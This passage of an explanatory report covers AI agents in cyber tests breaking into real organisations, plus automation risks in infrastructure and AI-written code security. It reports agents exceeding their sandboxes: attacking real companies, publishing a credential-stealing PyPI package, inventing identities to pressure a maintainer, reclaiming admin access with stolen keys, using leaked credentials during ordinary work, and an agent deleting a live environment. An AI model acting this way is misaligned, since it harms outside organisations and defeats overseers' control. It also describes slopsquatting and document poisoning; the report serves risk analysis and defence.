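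The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, at three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

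In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The agent could not reach the practice target, so it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, an agent that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

In the remaining run, the agent uploaded a malicious package to the Python repository PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the agent had never looked for. The company installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole its credentials, and the agent used them to go further into the company's systems.

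The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until 23 and 24 July. It sent notices on 27 July and reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything. An AI agent also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Until an organisation learns of a break-in, it has no reason to replace stolen credentials or check its records for changes.

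### An attack that a person stopped

*Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

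In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. The institute found no resulting harm, but it observes that in several cases people's vigilance prevented harm that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped.

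The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed cases on the same day as the institute, and that some of the attempts in the two disclosures succeeded.

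The delays varied greatly.

| Case | Who noticed first | Time until someone noticed | Time until the tester notified an affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Up to 5 days | 9 days |
| Earliest Anthropic break-in | Anthropic | At least 12 weeks | At least 12 weeks |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | 3 days | Up to 10 days |

Hugging Face had live monitoring and specialist staff. The organisations in Anthropic's cases learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic reviewed its records and told them, which a criminal would not have done.

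### Were ordinary weaknesses enough?

Anthropic says that its models broke into the three organisations in its disclosure through things like weak passwords and services that required no login, and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. Security specialists have warned about both weaknesses for decades, and fixing them requires no new technology.

Hugging Face was harder to break into. The agents had to find flaws in its data processing and chain several steps, and they had already used previously unknown flaws to get out of OpenAI's sandbox. Even so, ordinary carelessness helped them. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, the kind of leak that GitGuardian counts on GitHub.

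An agent can try many targets with little effort, so a few badly protected systems matter more than one would expect from the average level of security. Suppose one internet-facing system in 2,000 has a hole that an agent can easily use. An agent that tries 9,000 systems has about a 99% chance of finding at least one such hole. If owners close half of the holes, the chance is still about 89%. The search would be likely to fail only if owners made such holes very rare.

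### How far the damage spread

The attack spread widely inside Hugging Face but did little damage outside it. The agents used an account at an outside storage service as a staging area, broke into a program that one customer was running at the cloud company Modal, and downloaded a private file from a Hugging Face user's account. But many organisations build products on models from Hugging Face, so tampering with popular models could have done far more harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company's checks of its published software found no problems.

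That result is reassuring about this incident, but it is weaker evidence about how much harm the same access could have allowed. The agents were looking for information about a test, though they also altered one private code repository and opened a draft change to the code, which never reached any released product. Someone who wanted to insert malicious code into software used by thousands of companies would have used that access differently, and the incident doesn't show whether Hugging Face's defences would have stopped them.

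The agent's malicious package on PyPI did limited damage for a similar reason. Unlike LiteLLM, it had hardly any programs depending on it, and PyPI's security systems removed it automatically.

### How people regained control

Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cited in Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across the company's machines. Staff struggled to tell it from genuine malicious code, so they rebuilt any system they were unsure about.

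AI helped Hugging Face with the recovery. The company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Hugging Face says this let it finish in hours work that would usually take days. It advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they need one. An organisation without the staff or computers to run a model itself could be left without AI help during an attack.

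OpenAI first tried to regain control by rebuilding the download service on 5 and 6 July, but this kept the agents off the internet for only about two days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a key that earlier agents had stolen and left in the service's storage, and used it to become administrators again. OpenAI then blocked the test entirely, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and removed the service from that research environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

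These measures worked partly because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, where staff could shut them down. Hugging Face could expel the agents from its systems but could not switch them off. A hostile operator could have let them keep trying to break in.

### Do the tests tell us anything about normal use?

The developers argue that these incidents are weak evidence of how the products people use would behave. They had switched off safeguards, asked the agents to hack, and in some cases set tasks that were impossible or wrongly described. In later, preliminary experiments with the same kind of test, OpenAI found that its models attacked outside systems less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did. Both companies are assessing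 their own products, but the safeguards plausibly make a large difference.

The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In a UK AI Security Institute test, agents running on Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The institute used a single difficult task and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, whereas Anthropic searched many kinds of test and counted only break-ins. Neither figure is a reasonable estimate of the rate for an agent that books travel or pays invoices.

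However, some of the behaviour began in work unrelated to hacking. In May, during OpenAI's training runs, one agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it searched for the file using a leaked Hugging Face credential. Later that month, other agents in a research workload used leaked credentials to create a repository and run a small program on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between that activity and the July attack. These agents also lacked the safeguards of a commercial product, but nobody had asked them to break into anything. An agent doing ordinary work could likewise need a file it cannot reach and find a leaked password that would give it access.

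There is some evidence that newer models behave better. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7, the oldest model involved, continued its attack after recognising in its written reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then mistakenly concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research model, stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against concluding much from the three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

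The weak passwords and leaked credentials belonged to real organisations, whatever the agents' settings were. A released model's safeguards protect those organisations only from agents that have them, and a criminal can run an open-weight model without them.

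## Does running essential services with AI make their failures larger?

AI systems can also disrupt services without an attacker, by making mistakes in the work their owners give them. Automation can make such a failure larger in three ways. The system may act faster than people can check it. Many operators may depend on the same few models and cloud companies, so one fault reaches them all. Staff may also lose the skill or equipment to do the work by hand, which lengthens recovery. So far, AI mostly advises the people who run physical infrastructure, and the largest recent outages came from ordinary automation.

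The faster a system works, the more damage it can do before someone notices a mistake. Suppose noticing takes ten minutes. In that time, a clerk who changes one customer record a minute would spoil ten records, while a program that changes 20 a second would spoil 12,000, and someone may have to correct each one. Requiring a person to approve every change would prevent this build-up, but it would also remove most of the reason for automating the work.

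### Electricity

In power stations and other industrial plants, AI mostly monitors equipment and advises staff. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, lists typical uses at each level of an industrial network. Close to the machinery, some newer controllers run small, pre-trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. At higher levels, models check for early signs of faults, predict when a machine will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Large language models, the kind behind most agents, typically run in the business network and use data copied out of the plant. The list mixes established uses with possible ones and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how many operators have given AI direct control of equipment.

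How much control people can keep depends partly on how much time they have. Sharma and Pursiainen match four human roles to different kinds of infrastructure work.

| Human role | Work it suits |
|---|---|
| None in routine operation | Balancing loads within milliseconds, when people are too slow to stop a cascade |
| Watches, and can override | Predictive maintenance and steady running |
| Must approve each action | Restoring or rerouting a service |
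| Sets goals and limits | Large failures, cyberwarfare and events that nobody planned for |

An operator who can only override an AI system has to notice a problem before intervening. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Requiring operators to approve actions first is safer, but they can approve a bad one. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical grid company whose staff diagnose faults with an AI assistant that has no direct control over the grid. An attacker corrupts a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks normal. A busy operator accepts it. The change puts stress on neighbouring systems, and the error spreads further as other tools reuse the same false information.

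Electricity companies can restore power by hand after losing their control computers if they have kept manual switches and enough people who know how to use them. In December 2015 attackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers manually and restored power within hours. Without the switches or the staff, a company would have had to repair its computers first.

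### Finance

Banks and exchanges have let software act without approval for much longer, because payments and trades happen too quickly for anyone to check each one. A fraud-detection model can decline a card payment while the customer is still at the till.

Most other uses of AI in finance leave people more control. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms in 2024, 75% were already using AI. Of the uses reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey is now two years old, and it gives a program that sorts emails the same weight as one that moves money.

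The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows what can happen when automated systems react to one another. US share indices, already down that day, fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. Prices began to recover soon after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. No person could have judged the situation and intervened in time, so the safeguard had to be automatic too. The trading programs were much simpler than today's AI, but the same problem would arise with faster or more capable ones.

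Most of these services can't realistically return to manual work. No bank employs enough people to check a day's card payments by hand. If a bank's fraud model failed, the bank would have to use simpler software, such as a program that applies fixed limits to the size of a payment. The simpler software would block more honest customers and miss more fraud, but most payments would still go through. The bank can fall back on it only if it has kept that software working.

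The survey also found signs that firms rely on the same few suppliers. The three most frequently named suppliers accounted for 44% of firms' mentions of AI-model suppliers and 73% of their mentions of cloud suppliers. Counting mentions doesn't show what proportion of payments would stop if one supplier failed, but two banks that compete for the same customers may well depend on the same cloud company.

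### Health care

Skill loss has been easiest to study in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. AI software marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor withdraws the camera, and the doctor decides whether each one is real and whether to remove it. Researchers can measure how often doctors find growths with the software and then without it.

Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was the only direct evidence of skill loss that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found.

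This result is worrying because missed adenomas can turn into cancer. But the researchers did not assign examinations to AI at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or doctors may have used the software on the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients in the unassisted group. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn, and the doctors may instead have paid less attention when the software was off.

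A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
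|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the software was removed, neither group found growths at a significantly different rate than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times what they had been, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's adjusted figure was 0.69, outside that range. The two studies counted different kinds of growths, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The Norwegian result makes a loss as large as the Polish one seem less likely to be typical, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss.

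Trainees may even benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software did better in later examinations, but it studied only six doctors, too few to settle the matter.

None of these studies covers doctors who have relied on AI for ten years or who never learned to work without it. They also test a mild kind of dependence, because a colonoscope still works when the software is off, and the doctor watches the screen even when it is on. Someone who supervises an automated pharmacy or an AI scheduling system may go months without doing the underlying work. Skill loss there could be much worse, but we can't estimate how much worse from studies of colonoscopy.

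### Cloud computing

Cloud companies rent out the computers that other organisations run their services on, and operate them with very little manual work. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the automation of Amazon Web Services disrupted apps, banks and public services in several countries. Two copies of a program that keeps internet addresses up to date interfered with each other and left the record for an important database empty, so other programs couldn't find it. According to Amazon, the automation could not repair the record, and engineers had to correct it by hand. The database was back in under three hours, but the services that depended on it did not fully recover until about 14 hours after the disruption began. The engineers had no established procedure for part of that recovery.

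On 18 November 2025, AI played a small part in an outage at Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to distinguish human visitors from automated ones, and it sends a file of the model's input settings to all its machines every few minutes. A database change doubled the file's size, which pushed it over a fixed limit and crashed the software that read it. Most traffic recovered after about three hours. Running the model had added another frequently updated file to every machine, and the outage came from that file rather than from a wrong classification by the model. A file of the same kind crashed the computers of CrowdStrike's customers in 2024.

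An AI agent seems to have directly caused at least one outage. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, had deleted and started to rebuild an environment it was working on. This interrupted a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending for 13 hours in December 2025, in a single region. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and called the involvement of AI a coincidence.

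Amazon has a point, because a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But an engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system to fix a problem in it, and if agents hesitate less, giving them such permissions is more dangerous. Amazon now requires a second person to review changes of this kind, which works whichever explanation is right. The outage was also far smaller than the one in October, which AI did not cause.

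### Different models, similar mistakes

An operator might try to avoid common-mode failure by using models from different companies. That helps if one company goes offline, but less so if the models make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

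Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. If the pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but will have a larger proportion of them in common.

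Suppose a hospital uses one model to check another, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. A mistake gets through if both give the same wrong answer. If they err independently and pick among three wrong answers at random, that happens in one case in 300. If they err independently but agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, as Kim and colleagues found, it happens in one case in 167. But the same cases may be difficult for both models. If both are wrong in exactly the same 10% of cases and still agree on 60% of them, a mistake gets through in 6% of all cases, or about one in 17. We can't work out where a real pair would fall between one in 167 and one in 17 from the 60% figure, because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong on the same case.

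They also simulated 20 employers screening applicants, each interviewing the quarter it ranked highest. If the employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many companies could similarly make the same choice if they asked AI how to respond to the same emergency. Twenty grid companies that all cut power to the same kind of customer, or twenty banks that all sell the same asset, could do harm that one acting alone would not.

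The tests used exam questions and résumés, and the models are older than the ones companies use today. The tests don't measure how often agents take the same wrong action in a control room. Still, they are good evidence against assuming that a second model provides an independent check. A thermometer, a fixed limit or a person looking at the machine is more likely to fail in a different way from the first model.

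### When AI services disappeared

In June 2026 the US government inadvertently tested how much companies around the world depended on AI. On 9 June Anthropic released two models: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. Three days later the government imposed export controls on both, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards.

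The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days.

Users fell back mainly on Anthropic's older models. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report, relays the company's instructions. New sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8. Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software failed until someone switched it to another model. So people using a chat window could carry on almost at once, but an unattended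 agent running on Fable 5 would have stopped unless its developer had planned for this.

Few organisations seem to have suffered much. Gartner, a technology research and advisory company, judged the immediate impact limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Hardly anyone had had time to build an essential service on it. Cyber defenders who had just gained access to Mythos 5 had a harder time replacing it, because that programme was meant to give them capabilities the older models lacked.

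The suspension was therefore an easy test. Losing every Claude model would be a much harder one, as would losing a model that companies had spent a year adapting their work to. Opus 4.8 was available as a replacement only because the order did not cover it. It came from the same supplier, so it would not have helped if the government had acted against the whole company.

Using several cloud companies would not have helped either, because customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost it too. A firm with contracts at all three had backup computing but still depended on one model. To keep working through this kind of withdrawal, it would have needed another company's model, or an open-weight one on its own machines, and software already tested with the replacement.

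Governments outside the United States took the episode as a warning. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes it as the first time Washington had effectively used what some had called a "kill switch". In a note on the suspension, the French AI and Digital Council says a long or large-scale cut-off of ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting is unlikely, but it considers the danger real. Businesses have been less alarmed. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that many still prefer American models and clouds because they perform better, and cites an EU estimate that the bloc relies on outside suppliers for over 80% of key digital products, services and infrastructure.

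It is unclear whether OpenAI's pause in September 2026 affected customers. After an agent got past internet restrictions during training, the company announced that it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press described this as a pause in training, which would mainly have affected OpenAI's own staff. A pause in tool use for customers would be a different kind of failure from the loss of Fable 5, because an agent without tools can still answer questions but can't pay an invoice or restart a server. It would halt a company that has handed over its operations to AI but barely affect one that uses AI only for advice.

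### Where automation makes failures smaller

Automation makes some failures smaller because nobody has to wait for a person to act. When a tree falls on a power line, modern equipment can locate the fault, open switches on either side of it and supply the undamaged sections from another line. In 2014 the US Department of Energy reported that, in the best cases, such systems had cut the number of customers who lost power by 45% and the total minutes without power by 51%. Most of these systems follow fixed rules, so they are evidence about automation more than AI in particular. Still, they show that reducing human involvement can both limit how far a failure spreads and speed up recovery.

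AI can also catch problems that people miss. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. It did not report how much older methods would have recovered, so the gain from AI is probably less than $1 billion. The evidence is better in colonoscopy. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that several randomised trials found more adenomas with AI than without it. Nobody has yet shown that this reduces deaths, because the follow-up studies would take years. AI assistance also led doctors to remove 39% more growths of a usually harmless kind.

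The promised benefits in heavy industry are less well documented. CISA gives the example of a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%.

Fault detection is especially difficult when faults are rare. Suppose a system checks 10,000 machines, of which ten are about to fail. If it catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy machines, it raises about 100 false alarms, and only one alarm in 12 is real. Staff who investigate every alarm will spend most of that time checking healthy machines, but if they stop investigating, they will miss the nine failures the system found. False alarms can also cause outages if operators shut down healthy equipment as a precaution.

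The argument for using AI is stronger in recovery, where a wrong suggestion often only wastes time. Hugging Face's analysis of the July break-in is one example. During an outage like Amazon's, an engineer could use AI to search the logs, then check its explanation before changing anything. AI can only help if it doesn't run on the service that has failed.

### What governments ask operators to keep

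The nine agencies advise operators to make sure a plant can run without its AI. They recommend building in a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and deciding in advance how poor the AI's results must be before operators switch. They also recommend adding AI failures to emergency plans, including how to bypass or replace the system. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

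Staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need in an outage, so the agencies want training to maintain them. Staff should also learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or what they can see and hear. This is a better safeguard than a second language model, for the reasons Kim and colleagues' results suggest.

Operators should ask suppliers whether a product can work on site without a constant internet connection, and should have the right to turn off its AI features. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a plant that replaces an old controller may start to depend on AI without the operator knowing, and the operator then can't plan for the AI to fail.

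The agencies also expect AI to create recovery problems that a fallback switch won't solve. Staff take longer to find a fault when they can't work out why a model acted as it did. Automatically linking more actions together also creates the tight coupling that Perrow warned about, which raises the risk of cascading failure.

All of this is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Its rules for high-risk systems will cover AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas, water and road traffic. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act requires that people can oversee these systems but doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. Overseeing a system is also easier than taking over its work.

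The nine agencies don't say how long an operator must be able to work by hand, or how often staff should practise it. A water company could therefore write a manual procedure, train its staff once and satisfy most of the advice. To find out whether the procedure worked, it would have to switch the AI off for a day, which costs money and carries some risk, or wait for the AI to fail.

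## Does AI-written code add flaws faster than they are caught?

AI is probably increasing the number of new flaws in released software, mainly because programmers who use it ship more code. Nobody has directly measured whether flaws are being added faster than they are caught. AI models often write insecure code, but so do people, and AI reviewers may catch flaws that human reviewers would have missed.

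The number of flaws that reach users equals the amount of code written times the flaws per unit of code, minus the flaws caught before release. Suppose a company writes 100,000 lines of code a month with one flaw in every 1,000 lines, and its reviewers catch half of the 100 flaws. If AI doubles the company's output and lowers the flaw rate by 30%, it would write 140 flaws a month, 40% more than before. The number that reach users would depend on how many the reviewers catch.

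| Situation | Flaws written | Share caught | Flaws released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| With AI, same quality of review | 140 | 50% | 70 |
| With AI, hurried review | 140 | 40% | 84 |
| With AI, better review | 140 | 70% | 42 |

To release no more flaws than before, the company would have to catch about 64% of them.

### How much more code?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. A more cautious estimate, which removes company-wide trends, is that AI caused a 1.46-fold increase. The median pull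 request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code rose faster than the number of pull requests. This company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and most other companies have probably gained less.

Much of the extra code never reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who adopted the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions meant for others to use. This is probably because people still have to review the changes, combine them and launch the product.

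That gap matters because attackers can only break into programs that people run. If the attack surface grows with releases, and each release contains as much code as before, a 23% fall in the flaw rate would keep the number of new flaws steady. If it grows with code changes, the rate would have to fall by 64%. The required fall may be between the two, since each release may now contain more code. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

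Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in app marketplaces. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, but total use of newly launched apps has not grown, and a larger share of these apps attract almost no users. A flaw in an app with a dozen users can't spread far by itself, though it can still expose any credentials its users gave it.

### How secure is the code?

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading agents on 450 programming tasks built around 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what each program should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. Five of the six agents wrote working code about 90% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best on the combined measure, but its code was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks. The others ranged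 from 16.4% to 24.7%.

Wu and colleagues chose places where an earlier programmer had already made a serious mistake, and they favoured difficult ones. The results therefore don't mean that three-quarters of AI-written code is vulnerable, and they can't show whether AI is worse than people.

The agents did best when a simple local check would prevent the flaw, securing about a third of those tasks. One such check is that a program doesn't read past the end of a list. That mistake crashed CrowdStrike customers' computers, and safer programming languages can prevent it automatically. But the agents almost never withheld information that a user shouldn't see, because the instructions didn't specify who was allowed to see what.

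Some AI-written code is insecure because the prompt didn't ask for secure code. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt requesting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only about one percentage point.

*Are newer models better?* *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) found that a quarter to a third of programs were insecure at the first attempt. Veracode, which sells code-security tools, tested 11 newer models on 80 tasks for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Its announcement, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), gives an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models since testing began, almost unchanged in a year. The best new model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Claude and GPT-6 models led a later round in October, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security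 checks*, describes progress as slow.

A changing mix of models can hide improvement within each family. To avoid this, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave the same 119 tasks to successive models from seven companies. In every family, the newest model wrote secure, working code more often than the oldest. About 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs worked but were insecure, down from about 30% for GPT-4o two years earlier. Even if the number of programs doubled, a fall that large would leave slightly fewer that worked but were insecure. But the figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 28%, not significantly lower than for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some newer models also made kinds of mistakes that their predecessors had largely stopped making.

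So newer models are generally safer, though a company can't assume that every upgrade helps. These tests used short, separate functions, but an agent in a real project also reads the existing code and can copy its flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by having them fill in missing parts of real C and C++ programs. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw 91% of the time when similar code elsewhere in the program was secure, but only 42% of the time when that code was insecure. The average difference across five models was 35 percentage points. With only 20 pairs of tasks, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it was large for every model. Fixing an old flaw may therefore also prevent new ones.

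### Tracing published flaws to AI

Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes an attempt to count the published vulnerabilities that AI introduced. The researchers start with the code change that fixed a vulnerability, use the project's history to find the earlier change that introduced it, and check that earlier change for the signature of an AI tool. They then use a language model to assess whether the AI-written code was responsible.

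The monthly count rose quickly in early 2026, from six cases in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 cases between May 2025 and 24 March 2026. Panorama's *Vibe Coding* found months later that the list still ended on that date, so we can't tell whether the rise continued.

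The method misses most AI involvement. Only 24% of the 46,831 security notices it covered included a fix from which the flaw could be traced. Many AI tools leave no signature, and developers can remove the signatures that others leave. *LLMVul* (2026) found signs of AI in 2.2% of 321,000 code changes, while Veracode estimates that AI writes roughly half of new code. The two figures cover different code, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

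Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, estimated in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the real number of cases was five to ten times the 78 identified. He based this on projects such as the agent program OpenClaw, which has more than 300 security notices but only about 20 with clear signs of AI. Even 780 cases would be less than 2% of the notices covered. That small share doesn't show that AI writes safer code than people, because we don't know how much code each has written, and many flaws in recent code are probably still undiscovered.

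### Invented package names

Most programs use packages, which are code that other people have published. A language model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist, because the name resembles those of real ones. Usually the installation fails and the programmer notices. But an attacker can ask popular models common programming questions, note which invented names keep coming up, and publish malicious packages under those names. The next person or agent to follow the model's advice installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

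The three-day wait that PyPI recommends for new releases protects less well against attackers who register package names that models already suggest, because they can do so months ahead. When an agent installs packages without asking, the programmer also loses a chance to notice the strange name. It is safer to let agents install only packages from an approved list, or to have a person check who publishes a package before anyone first uses it.

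### Instant software

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (CSO, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier considers a future of "instant software", programs that people ask AI to write whenever they need them and perhaps delete afterwards. He thinks today's instant software is generally full of vulnerabilities, because AI writes insecure code and the people asking for it often don't understand security.

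Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for small programs to automate routine work. Every program had exploitable flaws, and nine of the 17 kinds of flaw appeared in code from all three products. The researchers used another AI tool, Claude Code, to find the flaws, so some may be less serious than they looked.

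Small programs can become more dangerous with age. Suppose a clinic's receptionist has AI write a program that sends appointment reminders, and then takes another job. The program keeps running with access to patient records. When someone discovers a flaw in one of the software packages it uses, nobody at the clinic knows that the program needs an update. If the clinic had bought commercial software instead, the supplier could release a patch.

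Schneier also sees reasons for optimism. An attacker usually can't get a copy of a program written for one office, which makes its flaws harder to find. Those flaws also don't last long if the owner soon deletes the program. Millions of different programs would provide the diversity that Geer and colleagues wanted. And if AI could find and fix flaws as it wrote software, new programs might have almost no flaws that attackers could easily find. He expects older software to remain the harder problem, particularly in industrial equipment that has no security team or can't accept patches.

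The argument about diversity is only partly convincing. Different programs can share the same kinds of mistakes, as Kahn and Hastings found, and they often use the same packages. An attacker doesn't always need the code, because an agent can try common attacks on thousands of websites, much as one of Anthropic's did when it scanned about 9,000 targets. Deleting a program removes its flaws, but Schneier himself expects much instant software to stay on networks for a long time.

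### Can AI reviewers catch more than people did?

Human review has not kept up with the extra code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People also reviewed less closely, leaving written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. Review can be even less careful in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted pull requests written by people working with AI had no outside comments or reviews.

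Less human review doesn't necessarily mean more flaws. In a study by He and colleagues, the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. That is reassuring about mistakes that break a product, but a program with a security flaw can run normally for years, so developers may have no reason to undo the change that caused it.

The best evidence for AI review comes from the same experiments in which agents copied flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average. If AI reviewers caught that share of the example company's 140 monthly flaws, the company would release about 42, fewer than the 50 it released before AI. Agents can apparently recognise many of their own mistakes, and they can check every change without getting tired.

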